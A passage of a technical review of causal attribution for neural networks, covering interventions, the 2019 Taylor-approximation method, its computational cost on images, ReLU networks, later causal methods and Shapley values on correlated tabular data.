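# Feasibility of causal attribution for neural networks on large real-world datasets

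## What causal attribution measures and why large data makes it hard

Causal attribution methods measure how much each input to a neural network affects its output. An analyst sets an input to a chosen value, runs the network and records how the output changes. These methods are part of explainable AI, the study of why models produce their outputs, and use mathematics from statistical work on cause and effect. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) proposed what they believed was the first attribution method for neural networks based on causal principles.

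A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as four measurements of a flower or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Training fixes the constants inside the function, and after that the analyst can run it as often as she likes. One run on one input is called a forward pass, and analysts measure the computation an intervention requires by counting forward passes.

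An attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) note in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this number is meaningful only once someone has specified what the input should have been instead. A common choice is to compare the output with the network's average output over the data, so that the attributions account for the difference between the two.

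### Interventions and structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value from its causes and from noise. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it by four parts: background variables, which come from outside the model; observed variables; a function that determines each observed variable from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

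The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is on, and the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention, written do(x = a), sets a variable x to the value a regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for x with x = a and leaving every other equation unchanged. If a cook forces the flame to 1 with kerosene and a match, the meat comes out rare and the gas level stays at 3. A cook who only observes a flame of 1 on a working grill, however, can infer that the gas is low too.

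Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a neural network has the form of a structural causal model. A fixed equation computes each neuron's value from the neurons in the layer below, and substituting these equations into one another leaves a model with only inputs and outputs. The individual causal effect of setting an input to a given value, written do(xᵢ = a), is the change in output for one example. The average causal effect is the output under the intervention, averaged over the other inputs, minus a baseline. The method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden common cause. For images, they defend this assumption by arguing that someone can paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels.

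### One network, several answers

Suppose a network takes two inputs, returns the first and ignores the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The average output is therefore 0. If x₂ = 2, how much does that value matter to the output?

Setting the network's second input, x₂, to 2 and drawing x₁ from its usual distribution gives an expected output of 0. Among cases where x₂ is already 2, the average output is 1.6, because the expected value of one standard normal variable given the other is the correlation times the other's value, here 0.8 × 2.

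A more ambitious option is to change x₂ in the world, then measure both variables again and feed them to the network. The result depends on why the variables are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁ by the equation x₁ = 0.8x₂ + noise, setting x₂ to 2 raises the mean of x₁ to 1.6. If a common cause z drives both, with each equal to 0.894z plus its own noise, the correlation is again 0.8, but setting x₂ to 2 breaks its dependence on z and leaves the mean of x₁ at 0.

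| What someone does | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Sets x₂ = 2 in the network's input | 0 |
| Observes that x₂ = 2 | 1.6 |
| Sets x₂ = 2 in the world, where x₂ causes x₁ | 1.6 |
| Sets x₂ = 2 in the world, where a common cause links them | 0 |

The two versions of the world produce the same data, so even a billion rows would not be enough to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that, with linear equations and normally distributed noise, patterns of dependence cannot determine the direction of a causal arrow between two correlated variables. Other assumptions, such as non-normal noise, sometimes make it possible to infer the direction.

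Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two main attitudes in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An attribution is true to the model if it credits only inputs the network itself uses, so here it gives x₂ no credit. An attribution is true to the data if it also credits inputs that act through, or correlate with, the inputs the network uses. The second label is loose because it covers both the observer's 1.6 and the answer of the person who changes the world, which differ when the inputs have a common cause.

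### The argument for each

Janzing and colleagues argue that the unused input should score zero. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the program. The two normally match, but an analyst can enter any numbers without changing anything in the world, so she only needs to know that the inputs cause the output. She holds the chosen input at its value and draws the rest from their ordinary joint distribution. Conditioning on the observed correlation instead wrongly credits the unused input. In their version of the example, the two inputs are binary and always equal, and a Shapley value (an input's contribution averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be added) computed with conditioning gives the unused input a score of plus or minus one quarter.

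They also ran a test on real data. They drew four features at random from the 561 in a set of smartphone motion recordings, fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three, and compared attribution scores with the contributions that the model's coefficients imply. Over 1,000 repetitions, the scores that ignored correlations came closer to those contributions. The result is a little circular, since treating the coefficients as the right answer assumes that an unused input deserves no credit.

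Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the distinction between the network's inputs and the features in the world. They argue that people who ask why something happened usually want its causes, and that an attribution limited to direct effects misses root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through another of the network's inputs. Their example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted similar counts, 6,117 and 6,241. Scores that count only direct effects explain both predictions in much the same way, by the temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and scores that include the season's effect on temperature distinguish the two days.

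Causal attribution requires causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues concede that a complete causal model is hardly ever available, so they use a rough ordering of the variables and a judgement about whether variables with the same place in the order share a hidden cause or influence one another. Given that knowledge, x₂ gets no credit under a common cause, whereas it would still get some from scores based on observation alone.

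Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. A refused loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the attribution should explain the bank's model. Changing a feature the model does not use would not help the applicant. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them to the average in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking was true to the model.

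A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and constructed an artificial response from 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Attribution scores that spread credit over the group recovered more of the 40 genes than scores that credited only the genes the model used. But the second kind of score did about as well when the linear model itself spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the first kind of score took six hours.

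Scores based on observation can also be useful to auditors. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, yet body mass index still got a nonzero observational score because it correlates with waist circumference and the other inputs. The same effect could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its builders left out.

Much of the dispute, then, is about which question someone is asking. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on attribution with dependent inputs, similarly concludes that versions of Shapley values differ under correlation because they estimate different quantities. Someone who wants to know what the network would do with a different x₂ should get 0, while someone who wants to know what learning x₂ = 2 reveals about the prediction should get 1.6. Anyone who plans to change x₂ in the world needs a causal model first, and even then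 gets an answer about the network's prediction, which may not match the real outcome.

### Three obstacles

Setting one input to one value on one example takes a single forward pass, but estimating an average effect requires trying several values of each input on many examples. With four inputs, ten values and 150 examples, that takes 6,000 passes, or six seconds at a thousand passes a second. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so trying ten values of each on 1,000 examples would take about 1.5 billion passes, or seventeen days at the same rate. Changing inputs one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. If the output is 1 whenever either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, switching off either one alone has no effect, so detecting such cases requires intervening on combinations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of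 the field, report that computing exact Shapley values for d inputs takes on the order of 2ᵈ passes, which is more than a billion for thirty inputs. Accounting for correlations between inputs requires still more computation, and Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, describe the sampling methods that do so as computationally prohibitive in high dimensions.

Correlated inputs cause two problems. First, setting one input while the others vary freely creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the two-input example, x₁ is negative in half of the cases an analyst builds with do(x₂ = 2), but in only about four in a thousand real cases with x₂ = 2. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling one column of a table can produce retired children and people who finished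 high school before they were born. The network is extrapolating on such rows, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes misleading importance scores to the combination of flexible models and correlated features. Second, correlation makes it hard to separate causes. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, and for every correlated pair someone would have to decide which variable influences the other, or whether something unmeasured drives both. Looking at the network does not help, since two networks can fit the data equally well while relying on different members of a pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under strong correlation no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that conditional scores do not avoid this limit when the two inputs have equal effects and symmetric places in the causal graph.

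Attributions are also hard to check because there is usually no ground truth, an independently known effect to compare them against. Nobody can read the answer off a large network's formula as they can for f = x₁, and methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers often build known effects into their data, as Chen and colleagues did with their 40 genes. Michiels and colleagues had exact causal effects only for a synthetic benchmark whose equations they had written themselves, and for real cells they had to use an approximate causal graph. Good results on such constructed data are encouraging, but the equations behind the data are usually much simpler than anything in a cell.

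### Two kinds of check

Faithfulness is how closely an attribution matches the effects of interventions on the network. Anyone with access to the network can compute it by running enough forward passes. A typical test removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the output falls.

Widely used attribution scores can be poor measures of causal effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features extracted from inside a language model with the effect of steering each feature directly. SHAP is a common way of estimating Shapley values. The correlation for importance was 0.256 or 0.279, depending on the kind of probe used for the scores. There was no significant agreement on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

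This kind of check can mislead because removing inputs also takes the network off-distribution. The output may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, regardless of what the removed parts contributed. One remedy in Sarpong and Commey's survey is to retrain the network on the altered data before measuring, but this requires a full training run for every measurement and means the analyst is testing a new network. The survey also describes how a builder can deliberately train a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the unusual inputs that some attribution methods generate.

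Checking an attribution against the world requires an experiment that changes x₂ itself, by a randomised trial or by switching off a gene, and measures what follows. In a drug trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who does. Such an experiment would distinguish the 1.6 from the 0 in the last two rows of the table, which no amount of observational data could do. Testing faithfulness cannot replace the experiment, because a score of zero for x₂ is perfectly faithful to the network in both worlds. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers, including that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, and conclude that no standard attribution method supports them without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. This limit matters little to the refused loan applicant, because the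 bank's model makes the decision, but the biologist still needs a laboratory experiment.

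## The 2019 method on flowers, digits and flight records

The direct way to find an input's average causal effect is to set that input to the same value in every training example, run the network on each one and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace this average with a formula evaluated at a single point, the mean of the training data. They do this because running through the data for every value of every input takes a long time, and because they expect the average to be noisy when a network has many inputs.

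The error of an average depends on how much the outputs vary and how many examples the analyst draws, however many inputs the network has, so the worry about noise is overstated. If the output lies between 0 and 1, an average over 1,000 random examples has a standard error of at most 0.016, whether the network has four inputs or 150,528. The analyst can also use the same examples at every value of the input she is studying, which cancels much of the noise when she compares values. The reason to use the formula is therefore its speed.

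### Inputs that do not cause one another

Without its hidden layers, the network's causal model is a single equation, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ). The method assumes that inputs do not cause one another, so the intervention do(xᵢ = α) does not change the joint distribution of the other inputs. The analyst can therefore compute the means and covariances once from the training data. For each intervention, she then sets the mean of xᵢ to α and its variance and covariances to zero.

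*Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models* (Balasubramanian, 2022), a talk by the method's senior author, calls this setting "often valid". It is always valid for questions about the network alone, but not for questions about the world when one input affects another, as season affects temperature.

It also fails inside some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. If the network's output at one step becomes an input at the next, changing an early input changes the later ones. The analyst must then rerun every training sequence with the changed value and compute new means and covariances from the results. These runs give her almost everything she needs to average the outputs directly, so the formula saves her little work.

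### A formula at the mean input

A second-order Taylor approximation replaces a function near a point by its value there, plus a term for its slope and a term for its curvature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expand the network around the mean input μ, with xᵢ set to α, and average over the other inputs. The slope terms vanish because deviations above and below the mean cancel, which leaves

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₗ Hⱼₗ Cⱼₗ

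Here Hⱼₗ is the network's second derivative with respect to inputs j and l, taken at μ, and Cⱼₗ is the covariance of those inputs under the intervention. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², where x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, the true average at x₁ = 3 is 3, because x₂² averages 1. The first term of the formula is 3 × 0² = 0. The second derivative with respect to x₂ is 6, and half of 6 times the variance is 3, so the formula gives the right answer. It is exact whenever the function is at most quadratic in the other inputs. For more complicated functions, its accuracy depends on how well the curvature at one point describes the network across the whole spread of the data.

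The analyst repeats this calculation at evenly spaced values across the input's range and fits a polynomial to the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the fitted curve a causal regressor and choose its order by Bayesian model selection to guard against overfitting. The regressor gives the expected output at any input value without running the network again, and a variance that shows where more samples would help.

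The baseline is the average height of this curve, assuming that every value between the input's minimum and maximum is equally likely. In the example, the curve is the straight line y = x₁, so if x₁ ranges from 0 to 4, the baseline is 2. Setting x₁ to 3 therefore has an average causal effect of +1, and setting it to 1 has an effect of −1. An input with a flat curve has an effect of zero at every value. The effects of different inputs need not add up to the prediction.

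The method gives a particular value of an input the same score in every example, whatever the other inputs are. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this as an advantage over Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For f = ab with the reference (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the different scores misleading because a has not changed, but someone asking about a particular prediction would want to know about this difference, which an average effect hides.

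### The experiments

The iris data set has four inputs (the length and width of a flower's petals and sepals) and three species to predict. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a three-layer network on it and plotted the curve for each input and species. Small petals favoured *Iris setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*. They also trained a decision tree, a model that classifies by simple thresholds. It assigned each species the same petal widths that had strongly positive effects in the network. The curves also matched the data, including a reversed trend for sepal width.

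This shows that the curves are sensible, but only weakly tests whether they are correct. Petal length and petal width have a correlation of 0.96 in this data set, so a network could rely mainly on either one and still agree with the tree. A direct comparison would have been easy, since averaging over all 150 flowers takes only seconds.

A second experiment used artificial sequences whose relevant inputs were known. The first three numbers in each sequence were all near +1 or all near −1, depending on the class, and the rest were noise around zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a very small recurrent network that classified 98.94% of the sequences correctly. Their method gave the first three numbers scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2.

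To find out whether the network used the third number, they replaced each of the three in turn with noise across a million test sequences:

| Number replaced | Causal score | Integrated Gradients score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The causal method correctly gave the third number a score of zero, while Integrated Gradients incorrectly gave it a nonzero score. The sizes of the causal method's other two scores are less convincing. It ranked the second number above the first, although replacing the first changed over two hundred times as many predictions. Replacing the second raised the average error slightly more, so the two measures rank the numbers differently. Even replacing the first number changed only 0.2% of predictions, presumably because the remaining numbers carried the same information.

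The flight-record experiment used a recurrent network trained on public NASA data to predict a flight's trajectory step by step. It examined one anomalous landing in which, according to the flight data recorder report, a slippery runway kept the pilot from braking in time and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. The method attributed the predicted lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown mainly to lateral and longitudinal acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and Integrated Gradients did not clearly distinguish the two flights.

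Chattopadhyay and colleagues say these results agree strongly with the report. The agreement is plausible, but it is based on one anomalous flight and one normal one. The report describes what happened on the runway and gives no effect sizes to compare with the attributions. Many different patterns of acceleration and roll could therefore have fitted it equally well.

The main experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, used an image generator with 20 inputs, called latent variables, and measured how each affected the pixels of the generated image. This is the reverse of attribution for a digit classifier, which measures how pixels affect the predicted digit. Ten of the variables selected the digit, and setting one of them brightened the pixels where its digit appears. Of the other ten, one rotated the digit, one changed its size, and eight had no visible effect.

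The digit experiment was a good test of the definition, because inspecting the generated images confirmed the effects. It did not test the Taylor formula, because the distribution of the latent variables was known and Chattopadhyay and colleagues could average the outputs over random samples directly. It also did not test attribution to many inputs, since the 784 pixels were the outputs. The researchers left convolutional networks, then the standard design for classifying photographs, to future work.

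### Counting the forward passes

Chattopadhyay and colleagues did train a digit classifier, with four hidden layers, to test a device for scaling up the formula. Computing the full Hessian takes about one backward pass per input, but the formula only needs the sum of its entries multiplied by the covariances. They split the covariance matrix into its eigenvectors, which are directions along which the data vary independently, and scale each to the spread of the data in that direction. For each scaled direction v, three outputs give the curvature along it:

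[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

Adding these values over all directions gives the required sum. On MNIST, each computation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation, and the two results agreed almost perfectly. At ten values for each of 784 pixels, the full set would take about five minutes instead of 6.6 hours.

The technique takes 2k + 1 forward passes for a network with k inputs, or 1,569 for an MNIST digit. They describe it as taking three, on μ, μ + εV and μ − εV, but V is a matrix with one column per input, so each of the last two is a batch of k images. A graphics processor can run such a batch in parallel, which explains the short time.

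For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, k is 150,528. The covariance matrix has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up about 91 GB at 32 bits each, and V is as large again. A big server could hold both. One decomposition is enough for all the inputs, because setting an input's entry in every direction to zero removes it from the covariance. The forward passes are the larger obstacle. This is what it would take to attribute one output to every input at ten values each, for a network trained on the 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet collection:

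| Calculation | Passes per input and value | Total passes | Time at 1,000 passes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct average over all 1.28 million images | 1.28 million | 1.9 × 10¹² | 61 years |
| Taylor formula with the scaling device | 301,057 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 14 years |
| Direct average over 1,000 random images | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 17 days |
| First term of the formula only | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 25 minutes |

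The scaling device takes about a quarter of the computation needed to average over the whole collection, but about three hundred times as much as averaging over a random sample of a thousand. Once a network has more than 500 inputs, a sample of that size takes less computation than the device. An analyst could reduce the device's computation by keeping only the directions in which images vary most, but the published version adds up all of them.

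Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the step size ε to 10⁻⁶, and dividing by ε² multiplies any rounding error by a trillion. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, rounding an output near 1 could cause an error of around 100,000 in the result. The calculation therefore needs 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower on most graphics processors.

The speedup was smaller in later tests than the seventy-six times measured on MNIST. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, applied the 2019 method to recurrent networks trained on three sets of simulated flights, with 48 to 96 inputs at each time step. The original formula took 65, 69 and 176 minutes. The scaling device cut this to 20, 41 and 91 minutes, a speedup of two to three times. It speeds up only the curvature term, and in recurrent networks rerunning the training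 sequences also takes a lot of time.

### The mean image and ReLU networks

On MNIST, the device closely matched the exact second-order term. This test did not compare the Taylor formula with a direct average, so it does not show whether the formula is accurate for images.

There is good reason to doubt it, because the formula uses the network's behaviour at the mean image to estimate its average behaviour on real images, which lie far away. The mean of many photographs is a grey blur without objects, and the mean of many handwritten digits is a smudge, so both are off-distribution inputs. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical photograph is about 97 units from the mean image.

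The derivation also assumes a smooth network. The iris network and most image classifiers are not smooth because they use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. All second derivatives are zero inside a region. The network's slope changes only at the boundaries between regions, and derivatives at a single point do not reflect those changes.

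Two ReLU neurons can compute f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂|. If x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true average output at x₁ = 0.1 is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.1. At x₁ = 2, the true average is 2.02 and the formula gives 2. Raising x₁ from 0.1 to 2 therefore adds 1.2 to the average output, while the formula gives an increase of 1.9. Subtracting a baseline does not remove the error, because the error varies with x₁.

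The regions are tiny in large networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest boundary, for various networks throughout training. The average was close to one divided by the number of neurons, though individual distances varied by many orders of magnitude. If this holds for an image classifier with a million neurons, the linear function at the mean image is exact only within about a millionth of a unit. A finite step can then cross a boundary, and dividing the resulting change by ε² can produce a very large false curvature.

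Classifiers usually end with a softmax, a smooth function that turns the network's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting off-distribution inputs, shows that in ReLU networks all the curvature of the probabilities comes from the softmax. An analyst can calculate this curvature from the slopes of the logits alone. In a ReLU network that predicts a quantity without a softmax, the second-order term is zero almost everywhere.

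The same structure greatly reduces the computation needed for the curvature term. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that the Hessian of such a classifier's loss, its training error on an example, has a rank no higher than the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss therefore curves in at most 1,000 of the 150,528 independent directions. An analyst could likewise compute the curvature term for the probabilities from the slopes of 1,000 logits instead of 301,057 forward passes.

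How much the remaining curvature matters depends on the network's confidence. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations with and without the Hessian of the loss, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard ResNet-50 classifier. The explanations were nearly the same when the classifier was confident but could differ substantially when it was not. The mean image is a grey blur, which a classifier is unlikely to label confidently, so the softmax term may well matter there. But that term describes only the curvature the softmax adds, and the logits themselves are wrong for most photographs.

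For logits, the formula reduces to its first term, f(μ), so the analyst changes one pixel of the mean image and runs the network once. Doing this for the whole photograph takes 25 minutes, but it measures the individual causal effect on one artificial image, not an average effect over real images.

Direct averaging would solve this problem, but average effects make more sense for inputs with a fixed meaning, such as petal width, than for pixels. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no single pixel position is likely to have much average effect on the score for "cat". A given value at a given pixel also gets the same attribution in every image, whether a black pixel in the top left corner belongs to a cat or to the night sky.

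### Later versions

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, object that the 2019 method requires access to the network's structure and parameters. Direct averaging does not need this access, and neither does the scaling device, which uses only outputs. Their alternative treats the network's recorded inputs and outputs as observational data and estimates each input's effect with six statistical methods designed for studies in which nobody controlled who received a treatment.

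The results depend heavily on how correlated the inputs are. For a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, the six methods gave similar estimates for age, from 15.2 to 16.8. For one of several closely related measures of vocal jitter, the estimates ranged from −4,804 to 23,826. Khademi and Honavar also studied a convolutional digit classifier, but they attributed its predictions to ten latent variables instead of the 784 pixels, mainly to make the results easier to display. Anyone who can query a network can also intervene on it, so relying on recorded data gives up the main advantage of studying a network over studying patients.

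Reddy and colleagues changed the assumption about the inputs by adding connections between them to match a known causal graph, so that education, for example, can affect predicted income through job role. The network learns these connections during training. An intervention on one input then changes the inputs it causes, and the analyst can separate direct from indirect effects. The method still uses the Taylor formula to average over the remaining inputs.

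This version requires training a new network, so it cannot explain an already trained one. It also reverses the 2019 assumption by allowing causal links between inputs but no hidden common causes.

They compared the estimated effects with total effects calculated from the causal graph. The table gives the average error for three methods, including the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues:

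| Data | Inputs | Examples | 2019 method | Causal Shapley values | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 3 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel economy | 5 | 392 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 7 | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 11 | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The new method had the lowest average error each time, though on lung cancer its lead over causal Shapley values was far smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also favours the new method, because the 2019 method leaves out indirect effects by design and Shapley values measure a different quantity. The "true" effects for the cars depend on a graph that Reddy and colleagues drew from domain knowledge and checked by asking the language model GPT-3.5 about each link.

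In tests on the flight simulations, storing means and covariances for representative flights and replacing the Hessian with a product of first derivatives cut the calculation time from between 65 and 176 minutes to three minutes or less. The product is only a rough approximation of the Hessian. For a linear network, the true curvature term is zero, but the substitute equals half the variance that the other inputs give the output. Subtracting the baseline removes this constant, but some of the error remains in a network whose slopes change with the chosen input.

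*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) examines how much each input contributes beyond what it inherits from its causes. The paper compares this to a relay race in which the first runner hands over the baton late and the second runner is responsible only for any further delay. Each input is a function of its causes and its own independent noise, and its intrinsic contribution is the share of the output's variance that this noise explains.

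In the earlier example of a network that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, suppose that x₂ causes x₁ through the equation x₁ = 0.8x₂ + noise. The output has a variance of 1, of which 0.64 comes from x₂ and 0.36 from the noise in x₁. The intrinsic contributions are therefore 64% for x₂ and 36% for x₁, whereas the 2019 method attributes nothing to x₂.

To separate the noise terms, Saha and colleagues train a causal normalising flow, an invertible network that generates realistic inputs from independent noise in the order set by a causal graph. They replace some of the noise terms, generate new inputs and run the original network on them. This avoids the Taylor formula and the mean input, and unlike the 2023 method, it can explain an existing network. When inputs interact, a contribution depends on which noise terms are already known, so they average it over different orders of the noise terms. Using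 only orders that respect the causal graph takes less computation than using all of them.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial examples, the same 392 cars and the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in the COMPAS data set. They had no ground truth, so they set the inputs that each method ranked as unimportant to zero and measured how much the output changed. A smaller change is better. Their method scored 0.25 on the cars, against 0.27 to 0.30 for most of the others, and 0.52 on the defendants, against 0.55 for the best competitor. On the artificial data, it tied with all but one of the other methods.

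These differences are small, and the test measures faithfulness to the network, while intrinsic contributions deliberately credit inputs for what happens outside it. The methods' rankings also differed for the defendants. Intrinsic contributions ranked recidivism first or second, while most other methods gave more weight to the number of prior offences. To examine this, Saha and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each input, but the accuracies, 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences, were too close to resolve the difference.

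The largest data set in either successor paper has 96 inputs, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 1,570 times as many. Both methods also require a graph of which inputs cause which, so faster hardware would not be enough to apply them to photographs. People can draw this graph for five properties of a car, but the pixels of a photograph have no comparable causal order.

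## Tables of correlated measurements

Medical and lending tables often have only tens of columns, far fewer inputs than a photograph. Each column has a fixed meaning, and people who know the field can usually suggest which columns influence which. The main difficulty is that columns can be strongly correlated. A public table of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan has 23 inputs, including the bills for six consecutive months, and one pair of bills has a correlation of 0.95. The Wisconsin breast cancer table has 30 measurements for each of 569 samples, and the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98.

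Analysts commonly explain predictions on such tables with Shapley values. Computing these values involves intervening on combinations of inputs, so they include effects that changing one input at a time would miss.

### Sharing out a prediction

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. A coalition S is a set of inputs whose values the network has, and v(S) is its expected output when it has only those. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

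φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Suppose a network predicts the risk of default from an applicant's income, debt ratio and missed payments. The average prediction is 10%, and hers is 40%. With only her income, the expected risk is 13%; with only her debt ratio, 16%; and with only her missed payments, 22%. Income and debt ratio together give 19%, income and missed payments give 25%, and debt ratio and missed payments give 34%. The table shows how many percentage points each input adds in each order:

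| Order | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt ratio, missed payments | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Income, missed payments, debt ratio | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payments | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Debt ratio, missed payments, income | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Missed payments, income, debt ratio | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Missed payments, debt ratio, income | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 10 | 16 |

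The three values add up to 30, the difference between her prediction and the average. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list this as one of four properties, and only Shapley values have all four. The other three are that inputs get equal values if they contribute equally to every coalition, an input gets zero if it never adds anything, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model.

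The example needed eight coalitions. Each added input doubles the number, because each coalition can include it or not, so n inputs have 2ⁿ coalitions. Each v(S) is also an average over many possible values of the absent inputs. Aas and colleagues used 1,000 draws per coalition. With that many draws, ten inputs take about a million forward passes, or 17 minutes at a thousand passes a second. The 23 inputs of the Taiwanese table would take 8.4 billion passes, or 97 days, for one customer.

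Kernel SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes this practical. Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression that predicts v(S) from which inputs are in S. Very small and very large coalitions get most of the weight. With ten inputs, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. An analyst can therefore sample coalitions at random in proportion to their weights and fit the regression to that sample. Two thousand coalitions with 100 draws each take 200,000 passes, or a little over three minutes.

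The sampling error is tolerable at this size. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads ran Kernel SHAP twenty times on one small network trained on the breast cancer table, each time using different background rows to fill in the absent inputs. With 50 background rows, 11% of the 435 pairs of inputs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, and with 200 rows, 4% did.

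### Filling in the absent inputs

A network needs a number in every column, so the inputs outside the coalition still need values. The marginal version, also called interventional, copies these from randomly chosen rows of the table, ignoring the values already fixed for the coalition, so it needs no statistical model.

These draws can create impossible rows. An applicant who earns $10,000 a month and pays $500 of it towards debts has a debt ratio of 5%. When the ratio is absent, the marginal version may replace it with another applicant's 60% while leaving her income and payments unchanged. In the breast cancer table, it can produce a nucleus with a mean radius of 20 and a perimeter of 60, although a circle of that radius has a perimeter of about 126.

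Rows with impossible combinations of values don't distort marginal scores in a linear model, because an input's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, whatever the correlations. A neural network's output on such a row depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and the marginal score averages these outputs with those from realistic rows.

The conditional version draws the absent inputs from cases that match the known values. If income is $10,000 and payments are $500, it fills in a ratio of 5%. This requires an estimate of how the absent inputs are distributed given the known ones, for every coalition except the empty and the full one. With ten inputs, that means estimating 1,022 distributions.

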